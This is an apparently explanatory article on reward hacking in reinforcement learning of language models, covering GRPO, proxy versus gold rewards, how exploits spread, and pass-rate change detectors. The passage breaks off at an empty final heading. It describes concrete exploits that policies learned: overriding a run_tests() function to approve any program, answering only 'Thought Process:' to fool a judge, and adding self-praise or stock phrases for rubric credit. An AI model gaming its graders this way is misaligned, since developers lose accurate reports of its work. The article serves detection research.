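# Training-time signals of sudden exploits and of gradual reward drift

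## Proxy rewards, gold rewards and the two kinds of training

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an optimiser changes the model to make responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Earlier stages of training teach the model to imitate existing text. Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever scores well, so it can take the model beyond the examples its developers have. Developers use it for mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer, and for open-ended work that software cannot check, such as medical advice.

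The score rarely matches what the developer wants. A wrong program can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a model that grades essays can give too much credit for certain phrases. If training optimizes such a score for long enough, the score may rise while the quality of the responses stays the same or falls. Researchers call this reward hacking. It can dominate a run within tens of steps or build up over hundreds, and developers look for early signs of it in the measurements they collect during the run.

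### One step of training

Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. A training step starts with a small batch of prompts, and the policy produces several responses, called rollouts, to each. When the model works as an agent, using tools over many turns, the whole attempt is one rollout. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), a study of reward hacking in programming tasks, used 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt by default, or 256 rollouts per step.

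A common way to turn the scores into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced as a variant of an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization. GRPO compares each rollout only with the other rollouts for the same prompt. It takes the rollout's reward R, subtracts the group's mean reward μ, and divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

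The result, A, is the rollout's advantage. The optimiser makes a rollout's text more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of each update.

Standardising rewards within the group gives rare successes large advantages. Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts for a prompt and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. By the formula that *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives for groups of this size, a lone pass has an advantage of about 2.5, while each of six passes has about 0.5. The lone pass gets the same advantage whether it is an honest solution or a trick. If all eight rollouts get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal, a weakness of GRPO that *RePO* (2025) describes.

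### Rewards from tests and rewards from judges

In coding training, the scoring procedure runs the policy's program against a set of tests. The usual rule, as *From &lt;Answer&gt; to &lt;Think&gt;* (2025) states it for GRPO, is a reward of 1 if an automatic check succeeds and 0 otherwise. Set-ups vary a little. Deng and colleagues gave 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more for code that passes every test, but nothing extra for passing only some of the tests.

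Medical advice has no test suite. In judge-graded training, a second language model reads the response and scores it, often against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that particular prompt. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted fraction met. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write it as

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

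where k is the number of criteria, w is a criterion's weight, and s is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as met and 0 if not.

A patient might ask why her haemoglobin has fallen during pregnancy. A rubric for the response might have three criteria: it states that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass, which dilutes the blood (weight 5); it lists at least three symptoms of anaemia (weight 3); and it advises her to consult a healthcare provider (weight 2). A response with the symptoms and the advice but no explanation scores (0 + 3 + 2) / 10 = 0.5.

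Rubrics can also contain faults to avoid, such as "recommends a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives these faults negative weights. A response earns the absolute value of a fault's weight when it avoids that fault. The reward is the total earned divided by the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, so it stays between 0 and 1.

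A rubric thus gives credit for partial progress, one criterion at a time, while a test suite usually gives credit only at the end. But this is only a tendency. Lyu and colleagues trained a policy on mathematics problems with a judge model that compared each answer with a reference solution and returned only a pass or fail. Some of their judges passed a lone opening brace as a correct answer.

### Proxy reward, gold reward and exploits

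The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whether from tests or a judge. The gold reward is a more trusted measure of what the developer wants. Developers use it for checking and keep it out of training. When the response is a program, the gold reward could be the result on a thorough set of hidden tests. The proxy-gold gap is the proxy reward minus the gold reward on the same responses. An exploit is a behaviour that earns proxy reward without earning gold reward.

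Deng and colleagues built a simple exploit into their programming tasks. The prompt told the policy that a function named run_tests() would evaluate its solution, but did not show the function. If the policy wrote its own run_tests() that approved any program, the scoring code would run that version and give full reward to a program that fails the real tests. They count hacks slightly more broadly than the definition above, including correct programs that come with a rigged test function, because they take the rigging to show intent. Some of the rollouts they count as hacks therefore deserved their reward.

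Exploits of a judge can be much harder to see. Suppose the response to the pregnant patient says only that lower readings are common in pregnancy. A lenient judge may infer the missing explanation and mark the first criterion as met. The proxy reward is then 1.0, but the gold reward is 0.5 because the explanation is not in the response. Mahmoud and colleagues call this "inferred content". They examined 53,447 cases in which a training judge credited a criterion that a panel of stronger judges unanimously rejected, and 17.9% involved inferred content.

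Studies differ in what they use as the gold reward. In an early study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model (a model that outputs a score for a response) in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences and optimised policies against the smaller ones. Lyu and colleagues could use a rule that compares the final answer with the reference solution, and it agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 responses. Yang and colleagues used a stronger judge model from a different company. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a gap between proxy and gold. Their proxy reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 for responses with a chosen quirk, such as self-praise, and the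 gold reward was the same judge's score without the bonus.

None of these is a perfect measure of quality. The three judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel each had a macro-F1 of roughly 80 out of 100 for agreement with medical and science experts, which is respectable but leaves room for error. A gold judge that applies the same rubric as the training judge will also miss any fault the rubric leaves out, however good the judge is.

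### Distance from the starting model

Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from another distribution, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. One can estimate it, in nats, by sampling responses from the current policy and averaging the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's current probability to its starting probability.

For example, if a model uses a certain trick in 1% of its responses before training and 50% after, with nothing else changed, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99), or about 1.6 nats. If the trick reaches 100% of responses, the divergence is ln(100), or about 4.6 nats.

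A KL budget limits the KL divergence. Many set-ups instead subtract a penalty proportional to the divergence from the reward during training, which slows the policy's movement without setting a limit. Deng and colleagues used a small penalty by default, and Lyu and colleagues used none.

KL divergence, measured in nats, reflects any change in the policy, good or bad. Gao and colleagues note that a policy can move a long way without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, and that a tiny, well-targeted change can alter its behaviour substantially. They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for a similar amount of optimisation, so a figure in nats from one method is a poor guide to the other.

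### What makes an alarm useful

An alarm is a rule that turns a measurement of the run into a warning, such as "stop if the pass rate jumps by more than a set amount". Its lead time is the number of training steps between the warning and the point at which exploitation dominates or gold reward falls. A false alarm is a warning with no exploitation behind it. Developers care about the number of false alarms per run because each one leads to an investigation or a needless halt. A missed run is one in which exploitation takes hold without a warning. Developers also consider the compute an alarm uses per step, or the fees for a judge model.

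Expensive monitors tend to be run less often, which can delay detection. The gold judge of Yang and colleagues cost 20 times as much as their training judge, so they ran it only every 20 steps. An exploit that spreads in 15 steps could go from rare to dominant between two checks. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) puts the cost of a simple classifier at roughly a ten-thousandth of the cost of a judge model reading the same transcript. In a set-up like that of Deng and colleagues, a monitor that reads every rollout incurs its cost 256 times a step.

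Many papers count false alarms per rollout, and even a low rate can produce many of them over a training run. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* compares detectors at a setting where each wrongly flags 5% of honest transcripts. With 256 honest rollouts per step, that means about 13 wrong flags at every step and nearly 4,000 over a run of 300 steps. A developer could not stop the run at each flag, so a usable alarm has to detect a rise above that background rate, and waiting for one shortens the lead time.

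Wang and colleagues scored detectors by the number of steps between the estimated and actual start of exploitation, and separately reported missed runs, variation between repeated trials and cost per run. All six runs in their main comparison contain an exploit, so it shows how often a detector misses one but gives little evidence of how often it would interrupt a healthy run.

### The reference onset

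To time an alarm, researchers must first decide at which training step exploitation began. This step is the reference onset, and there is no standard way to choose it. Three of the studies below define a threshold for it, but Yang and colleagues do not, so the natural marker in their runs is the peak of gold reward.

| Study | Source of reward | Reference onset | Measured on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Tests | First step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks | All training rollouts, every step |
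| Lyu and colleagues | Pass/fail judge | First of two evaluations in a row at which one type of exploit is at least 5 percentage points above its starting rate | 200 responses, every 10 steps |
| Wang and colleagues | Rubric judge with an added bias | First step at which the proxy-gold gap and the share of high-scoring responses with the quirk both pass a threshold | Training rollouts, averaged over five steps |
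| Yang and colleagues | Rubric judge | Peak of gold reward | Separate evaluation prompts, every 20 steps |

These choices can determine whether an alarm counts as late or early. If an exploit reaches 5% of responses at step 90 and 50% at step 130, an alarm at step 100 is 10 steps late by the rule of Lyu and colleagues but 30 steps early by the rule of Deng and colleagues. Lead times from different papers therefore cannot be compared directly, even when both are reported in training steps.

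Even within a single study, the onset can depend on the thresholds used to detect it. Wang and colleagues tried 12 pairs of thresholds on each run, took the most common result as the onset, and reported the full range. In one run, where the quirk was a stock closing phrase, the 12 estimates fell between steps 91 and 95. In another, where it was a three-part layout, they fell between steps 301 and 443. For a run like the second, the measured gap between an alarm and the onset depends mostly on the choice of thresholds. The timing of a peak in gold reward also depends on the gold measure. In a medical run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the panel's reward peaked at step 250, while the score on HealthBench, an outside medical benchmark, peaked at step 200.

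Onset also varies by chance. Deng and colleagues repeated each of eight training recipes ten times, changing only the random seed, and checked how well five of the runs predicted the other five. The median onset of one half differed from the median of the other by 24% on average. A lead time of a few steps in a single run is therefore weak evidence that an alarm would give the same warning in another run.

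## Why some exploits take over suddenly and others grow slowly

The faster exploitation spreads, the less lead time an alarm can give. In abrupt onset, one identifiable exploit rises from rare (1% of rollouts in the calculations below) to dominant (50%) within a short part of the run. In gradual drift, the proxy-gold gap widens slowly because the score slightly over-rewards many features of a response. No single exploit explains the gap, so correcting the score for any one of those features would leave most of the gap in place.

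Some runs fit neither definition. A single exploit can spread slowly, and a score can contain errors that do not grow. Such runs complicate the common assumption that coding runs fail abruptly and judge-graded runs drift.

### A model with two options

Suppose that on every prompt the policy either uses a certain exploit, with probability p, or makes an honest attempt, with probability 1 − p. The odds of the exploit are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, −4.6 to 1%, and −9.2 to 1 in 10,000.

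Now assume that each training step raises the log-odds by the same amount, c. If they start at L₀, then after t steps

ln(p / (1 − p)) = L₀ + ct

and solving for p gives

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(L₀ + ct))

When the log-odds of an exploit rise by a constant c per step, its probability follows an S-shaped curve. While the exploit is rare, its probability grows by a factor of about e^c per step, which still leaves it near zero for a long time. It climbs fastest around 50%, where each step adds about c/4, and levels off when few honest attempts remain. The takeover therefore looks sudden on a plot of the percentage, even though the log-odds rise at the same rate throughout.

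The assumption of a steady rise holds exactly under two conditions. Each update must multiply a response's probability by an exponential of its advantage, and the average gap in advantage between the exploit and an honest attempt must stay constant. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical study of training with faulty checkers, similarly models recurring types of response as competing for probability the way populations compete under natural selection. GRPO roughly satisfies the second condition. If honest attempts pass 20% of the time and the exploit always passes, the gap averages 0.8/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. That is 2.0 when the overall pass rate is 20%, 1.6 at 50%, and 2.0 at 80%.

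Real updates change the weights of a network, so the first condition is only an approximation. Suk and Duan (2026), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, proved that a gradient step with pass/fail rewards changes the log-odds of success on a prompt, to a first approximation, by the step size times a measure of how well the update points from failed responses towards successful ones. If q is the current success rate, the effective step size is proportional to q(1 − q) for plain policy gradient and to the square root of q(1 − q) for GRPO, so under both methods the log-odds rise more slowly while success is rare.

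On a prompt that the policy cannot solve honestly, every success comes from the exploit, so q = p. Suppose the exploit rate takes 23 steps to climb from 1% to 50%. If the log-odds rise steadily, the earlier climb from 0.01% to 1% also takes 23 steps. With everything else in the formulas held constant, that earlier climb instead takes about 210 steps under GRPO and about 2,100 under plain policy gradient. The takeover looks sharper in these two cases because the exploit stays rare for much longer beforehand.

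### A running example

In a hypothetical example, the policy produces 256 rollouts per step, and its honest attempts pass 20% of the time. An exploit that always passes starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Once training reinforces it, its log-odds grow by 0.2 per step.

The exploit first has to occur, which takes 10,000 rollouts on average, or about 39 steps. The wait has a 5% chance of ending within 2 steps and a 5% chance of lasting more than 117. Measuring the rollouts during this time cannot reveal the exploit, because none of them contains it.

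After that, growth is regular. Raising the exploit's probability from 0.01% to 1% takes a 4.6 increase in log-odds, and so does raising it from 1% to 50%. At 0.2 per step, each increase takes about 23 steps.

| Steps since reinforcement began | Share of rollouts with the exploit | Expected number in 256 rollouts | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.03 | 20% |
| 23 | 1% | 2.5 | 21% |
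| 35 | 10% | 25 | 28% |
| 46 | 50% | 127 | 60% |
| 57 | 90% | 230 | 92% |
| 69 | 99% | 253 | 99% |

The smooth curve is least realistic at the start. In the first 23 steps the exploit appears in only about a dozen of nearly 6,000 rollouts, so in a real run the early growth would come in jumps, and a few unlucky batches could delay it. A constant 0.2 also leaves out the slower start that Suk and Duan's formulas imply.

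Still, the example separates the wait from the speed of the climb, which a single onset step combines. The wait depends mostly on chance and on how often the untrained policy already uses the exploit. If the starting probability were 1 in 1,000, the average wait would fall from 39 steps to about 4. The speed of the climb depends on how much more reward the exploit earns than honest attempts. The random wait may partly explain why onsets varied so much between seeds in the coding runs of Deng and colleagues, since it alone can move the onset by tens of steps when rewards are identical.

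An exploit can become less common before it takes over. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes runs by Wu and Tang in which the policy could overwrite the program that evaluated it. At first, its attempts failed and became less common. Later they succeeded and the exploit took over, reaching 99.9% of rollouts in one model.

### Sudden changes and thresholds

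*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) is an early report of sudden changes. Pan and colleagues built four reinforcement learning environments with flawed rewards and compared agents of different capability, varying model size, how finely the agent could control its actions, observation noise and training time. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. In some cases, the agent's behaviour changed qualitatively once its capability passed a threshold, and the true reward dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues called these changes phase transitions and warned that they make safety monitoring difficult.

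Most of those comparisons are between different agents, so they give little information about how a single run unfolds. Later work provides some of that information. In the two-option model, an exploit can take over without crossing any threshold, because the learning process stays the same when the exploit's percentage starts to climb. A monitor could therefore give early warning in principle, if it can detect the exploit while it is still at 1% or less.

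*Rate or Fate?* uses the term "phase transition" in a different sense, to mean a threshold in the grader's accuracy. In the paper's model, wrong responses die out if the grader accepts a larger share of correct responses than of wrong ones, and grader errors mainly change how long this takes. If the grader accepts a larger share of wrong responses, they take over.

This result assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same throughout training. But a policy may learn to write the particular wrong responses that the grader accepts, which raises the error rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found that training can collapse completely even when the grader accepts very few wrong responses at the start. A low error rate measured before the run is therefore only weak evidence that training won't collapse.

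### How many small errors become drift

Gradual drift needs a different starting point, because there is no single exploit to follow. Write the judge's score for a response as

S = Q + E

where Q is the true quality and E is the judge's error, positive when the judge gives too much credit. Assume again that each update multiplies the probability of a response by an exponential of its score. For small steps of size η, the averages then change by

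change in mean Q ≈ η × [Var(Q) + Cov(Q, E)]

change in mean E ≈ η × [Var(E) + Cov(Q, E)]

The variances and the covariance are computed over the responses the policy currently writes to a prompt. They appear because training can only select for differences that exist among those responses. If all the responses are equally good, selection cannot improve quality, even when much better responses are possible.

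Early in a run, some responses are much better than others. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 0.20 across responses, the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the two are uncorrelated. The variances are 0.04 and 0.0025, so 94% of the rise in the score is real improvement, and the rest comes from a slow rise in the judge's error.

Later in training, the policy has learned most of what it can, and its responses are all about equally good. The score keeps rising, but more slowly, and most of the increase is error. If the standard deviation of quality has fallen to 0.03 and the judge's error varies as much as before, only 26% of the increase is real improvement.

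True quality can also fall if the features that earn undeserved credit tend to make responses worse, as padding does, and the negative covariance between quality and undeserved credit is larger in magnitude than the remaining variance in quality. With the later numbers and a correlation of −0.7, mean quality declines slightly at each step while the score still rises. Gao and colleagues measured a similar rise and fall in their gold reward.

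The two-option model explains why gradual drift takes so long. In the running example, the exploit's advantage over honest attempts is about 2, and its log-odds grow by 0.2 per step. Suppose instead that a judge overscores a stock phrase by 0.02, and that the judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 within a group. The phrase's advantage is only 0.1, so at the same learning speed its log-odds grow by 0.01 per step. It takes about 220 steps to go from 10% of responses to 50%. If the judge overscores 30 such features, the proxy-gold gap widens by 0.24 in that time, with each feature contributing at most 0.008.

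The same process can produce a sudden takeover or slow growth, depending on how much reward a behaviour gains and how often the policy already does it. Neither factor depends directly on whether a test suite or a judge gives the score, although a pass/fail test suite might seem more likely to make large errors.

### A judge-graded run that collapsed

Judge-graded training can change suddenly as well as drift. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a run that trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and returned yes or no. Partway through training, response length dropped sharply to under 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged.

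Afterwards, Zhao and colleagues gave the trained policy about 5,000 other questions. Its whole response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases. Most of the rest were similar openers, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct.

This error was large in terms of the model. When Zhao and colleagues tested the judge on five sets of questions, it accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer between 67% and 91% of the time, depending on the set. The exploit was probably not very rare either, because ordinary solutions often begin with a phrase like this and the policy only had to stop writing after it. The collapse happened within a run that made a single pass through the questions, in about 234 rounds of sampling with 128 questions each.

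Other judges make this error much less often. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter judge on an existing set of graded responses plus 20,000 solution openings labelled as wrong. The resulting judge accepted "Thought process:" at most 2% of the time on any of the five sets. It is still a language model that compares responses with reference answers, but the exploit would get almost no reward from it.

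Chance also affects whether an exploit takes over. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained policies against a pass/fail judge with ten random seeds. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses, which became fixed within about 170 steps. The other five did not collapse, as one might expect if a policy has to discover an exploit before it can spread.

Both judges gave only a pass or a fail, much like a test suite, so the common pairing could still hold. A judge that gives partial credit would test it better.

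### One known bias at a time

Wang and colleagues built such a test, an environment called CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), which they also used to compare detectors. A second judge checks for the chosen quirk and awards the 0.5 bonus described earlier, so the researchers can track the bonus and the ordinary rubric score separately.

The experiments used two sets of tasks: VerInstruct, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the medical benchmark HealthBench. Each set was tested with four quirks: certain words or stock phrases (lexical), a friendly closing (tone), self-praise, and a rigid three-part layout (format). The policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

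In two of the eight settings, tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench, the policy never adopted the quirk. Wang and colleagues suggest that these behaviours were too rare in those tasks for the policy to find in time. In the other six, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478.

| Tasks | Quirk | Reference onset (step) | Odds ratio, first 60 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
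| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

Exploits that started late could still grow quickly. In five of the six runs, the quirk's prevalence rose by at least 40% within 100 steps once exploitation had begun. The self-praise runs looked healthy for more than 450 steps and then changed quickly. A judge with a rubric can therefore produce abrupt onset, at least when one of its errors is worth half a point.

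The HealthBench lexical run also gives a rough check on the assumption that log-odds grow steadily. The quirk in that run was a closing phrase such as "feel free to ask". Among responses with very high scores, its frequency rose from 20% to 40% in 10 steps and from 40% to 60% in the next 8. Both increases are about 0.10 in log-odds per step, half the rate in the running example. With a smaller bonus of 0.3, the rate was less steady, falling from about 0.08 to 0.05. These figures leave out lower-scoring responses, so growth across all rollouts may have been different.

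The exception was the three-part layout on VerInstruct, which took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, or about 0.004 in log-odds per step. Wang and colleagues think the layout was hard for the policy to write. When they asked the untrained model directly for each quirk, it produced the layout in 66% of attempts and each of the others in at least 95%. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 made almost no difference to how fast the layout spread, although under the simple model a bigger reward should mean faster growth. This suggests that the policy's ability can determine how fast a quirk spreads even when the reward is large.

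Wang and colleagues use an odds ratio to explain the timing of onset. They divided responses from the first 60 steps into successes, which had an ordinary score above 0.5, and failures. The odds ratio is the odds of the quirk among successes divided by its odds among failures. If 4% of successes and 2% of failures contain the quirk, the ratio is about 2. A ratio above 1 means that the quirk tends to accompany good work, so training reinforces both together. If the ratio is below 1, the quirk tends to appear in poor responses, which offsets part of the bonus and delays the quirk's spread.

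The two self-praise runs fit this account well, with the lowest ratios and the latest onsets. The rest of the evidence is weaker, since there are only six points and the run with the highest ratio had the third-earliest onset. In the tone run, the 60 steps end 8 steps before the onset, so the ratio may partly reflect a rise that had already started.

How well the odds ratio predicts timing also depends on the window over which it is measured. Over the first 30 steps, the ratio was 1.01 for the format quirk on VerInstruct and 0.78 for the lexical quirk on HealthBench, yet the lexical quirk took off 210 steps earlier. The ratio also leaves out how common a quirk is at the start, which Wang and colleagues use to explain the two settings without exploitation. The ratio seems to be one of several influences on timing.

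### Faulty tests that did not cause drift

Ordinary test suites may offer a counterexample to the claim that coding training fails abruptly. They often accept programs that are honest attempts at the task but contain small bugs. If training slowly favoured bugs that the tests miss, the gap between test scores and actual correctness (the proxy-gold gap) would widen without any single exploit.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked for this effect and decided on the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP benchmark. One group of runs used the original tests as the reward, about three per task. The other used a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, and both used the same tasks, seeds and compute.

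The weaker original tests inflated training reward by 8.37 percentage points compared with the larger set, but the inflation did not grow. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger set was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend. On held-out tasks, the policies trained on the larger set did only 0.20 points better (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74).

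The larger test set is an imperfect measure of correctness. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed it and judged 47.57% of them to be wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty.

So the proxy-gold gap was there from the start and stayed about the same size. Zhang concludes that training selected errors the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. Samples from the untrained models support this conclusion. For 9 of 11 common errors, the wrong output was at least as common among accepted wrong programs from the untrained models as among those from training. An audit of the untrained model also predicted which tasks would reward wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

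Pass/fail scoring helps explain why the gap did not widen. A wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so when both appear in a group, training does not favor either. Both become more common, while programs that fail become rarer. In the running example, the policy can replace a method that passes 20% of the time with one that passes every time. Here, a similar switch is harder because a policy cannot easily deliberately produce a bug that three particular tests will miss.

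There was still some pressure towards wrong programs. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the larger set, so all of the positive advantage went to wrong programs. That share did not grow either.

Zhang also trained two other small models for 800 steps and found no growth in any of the 12 runs. For one of the two models, a rise of about four points would have gone undetected roughly 63% of the time. All the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and worked on short tasks, so these experiments don't rule out that a stronger model could learn which kinds of bug the tests tend to miss.

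### The grader or its errors

These cases suggest that whether an exploit takes over suddenly or grows slowly depends on how the grader's errors are distributed, not on the type of grader. Egashira and colleagues tested this more directly by keeping the same grader and changing its errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly, and added faults to the checker. Their runs used 256 rollouts per step, as in the running example.

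When the checker made random errors at a moderate rate, wrongly accepting or rejecting answers, learning was slower but usually reached about the same result, because the policy cannot learn to cause a random error. When the checker accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy learned to write imitation code with a made-up output. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker, according to Gupta and Joshi's summary. When the keyword was "Certainly", the policy put it at the start of otherwise normal solutions, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a keyword worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

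In another version, the checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer the policy gave, and learning stalled. One rule-based grader thus produced several outcomes. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than how often they occur.

The size of an error affects how fast exploitation increases, and its rarity affects how long exploitation takes to begin, provided that the policy can produce the error deliberately and without much difficulty. This is more accurate than saying only that rare, large errors cause abrupt onset and common, small ones cause drift. An error can be both common and large, as in the checker that accepted near misses, and exploitation then spreads quickly with almost no wait. A large error can also be so rare that the policy never finds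 it, which Wang and colleagues suspect happened in two of their settings.

The type of grader has an indirect effect because it limits which errors are possible. Under pass/fail scoring, every wrongly accepted response gets full marks, and no wrong response can score higher than a correct one. Small errors can add up in a rubric with many criteria, while a single error can change the score more when there are few. In the earlier example of the pregnant patient, giving credit for one missing explanation raised the score by 0.5, as much as the bonus in CHERRL.

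Some judge-graded runs have collapsed instead of drifting, both with pass/fail scores and with rubrics. There is better support for the assumption that coding training does not drift, because Zhang's faulty tests, the most natural candidate for drift, stayed flat. The closest thing to a slow failure under a rule-based grader comes from logic puzzles. Gupta and Joshi report that in a study by Helff and colleagues, the proxy and true rewards separated from about step 250 and were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale by step 500. But the policy had a single identifiable shortcut, listing the answers for individual cases without finding the general rule. The medical runs of Mahmoud and colleagues are closer to drift as defined here. Inferred content played a part in fewer than a fifth of the wrongly credited criteria, so most of the undeserved credit came from other errors.

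## Step changes in the pass rate

The pass rate is the share of a step's rollouts that pass the tests. Training already uses the test results, so tracking the pass rate takes almost no extra work. When an exploit spreads through a coding run, rollouts that would have failed start to pass, and a developer can set an alarm for an unusual jump. But the exploit has to be fairly common before the jump stands out from chance variation.

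### Building a change detector

A change detector compares each step's pass rate with a baseline, the pass rate expected from earlier steps. The baseline could be the average over 50 earlier steps, leaving out the latest 10 so that a new exploit does not immediately raise it. The detector then computes z, the number of standard errors by which the current pass rate exceeds the baseline. The standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in one step's pass rate.

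The simplest rule raises an alarm when z exceeds 3. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, can also catch smaller rises that persist. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero and changes at each step t:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

The allowance k is often 0.5, so the total S grows only when the pass rate is more than half a standard error above the baseline. Under ordinary noise, S keeps falling back to zero. The alarm goes off when S exceeds a threshold h, often 5. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, these settings give a false alarm about once every 930 steps.

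### How much warning it gives

In the running example, with 256 rollouts per step and an honest pass rate of 20%, the standard error is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 / 256, or 2.5 percentage points, so a jump of three standard errors is 7.5 points.

If a share p of the rollouts uses the exploit, the pass rate rises by 0.8p, because a fifth of those rollouts would have passed honestly. The pass rate jumps by 7.5 points when p is about 9%, or 24 rollouts. The exploit's log-odds grow by 0.2 per step, so it reaches half of the rollouts 11 steps later. In a healthy run, the same rule gives a false alarm about once in 550 steps, so a run of 300 steps has roughly a 40% chance of at least one.

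Comparing each step only with the one before is a poor way to detect the exploit. Even at its fastest, the exploit adds 4 points to the pass rate per step, about one standard error of the difference between two steps.

Pooling several steps reduces the noise. The average of five steps has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the alarm goes off once the average exploit share reaches only 4.2%. By then the share in the latest step is 5.9%, with 14 steps left before it reaches half. Pooling also delays the alarm, because the older steps in the window contain fewer exploits and lower the average. With a 20-step window, the warning shrinks to 13 steps. Longer windows help more with exploits that spread more slowly. If the log-odds grew by 0.05 per step, pooling 20 steps would extend the warning from 45 steps to 68.

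A CUSUM doesn't require choosing a window. The table shows a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, assuming every pass rate equals its expected value.

| Steps until half of rollouts exploit | Exploit share | z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 18 | 2.7% | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 16 | 3.9% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 15 | 4.7% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 14 | 5.7% | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| 13 | 6.9% | 2.2 | 6.0 (alarm) |

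The CUSUM detects the exploit two steps earlier than the simple rule and gives fewer false alarms. The improvement is modest, but an exploit that spreads this fast leaves little room for a larger one.

### Variation between prompts

Real batches are noisier than this calculation assumes. In Deng and colleagues' default set-up, the 256 rollouts come from only 16 prompts, and some prompts are much easier than others. If the policy's pass rate varies across prompts with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the batch pass rate is about 6.5 points instead of 2.5. The pass rate then rises by three standard errors only when a quarter of the rollouts use the exploit, which leaves fewer than 6 steps before half of them do.

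A developer can remove much of this noise by comparing each prompt's pass rate with its earlier pass rate. For the tasks in which the policy could write its own test function, Deng and colleagues sampled every prompt 1,024 times before training to estimate how often the policy hacked at the start. Such samples would also give a baseline pass rate for each prompt, which the developer would need to update as the policy improved.

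Prompts that the policy almost never solves are especially useful for detecting an exploit early. Suppose half of the batch, 128 rollouts, comes from prompts with a pass rate of 1%. Getting six or more passes from them in one step by chance is about as unlikely as a three-standard-error jump in the whole batch. If the exploit is equally likely on every prompt, these prompts average six passes when the exploit appears in just under 4% of rollouts, about 16 steps before it appears in half.

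Ordering prompts from easy to hard makes a plain pass-rate alarm less sensitive. If the honest pass rate falls from 20% to 12% as the prompts get harder, an exploit in 9% of rollouts brings the overall rate back to 20%, and the alarm doesn't go off. This order may also make exploitation start sooner. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the onset came earlier with easy prompts first than with many of the other orders. They suggest that correct programs become rarer towards the end of such a run and so compete less with the exploit.

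### Honest jumps and hidden exploits

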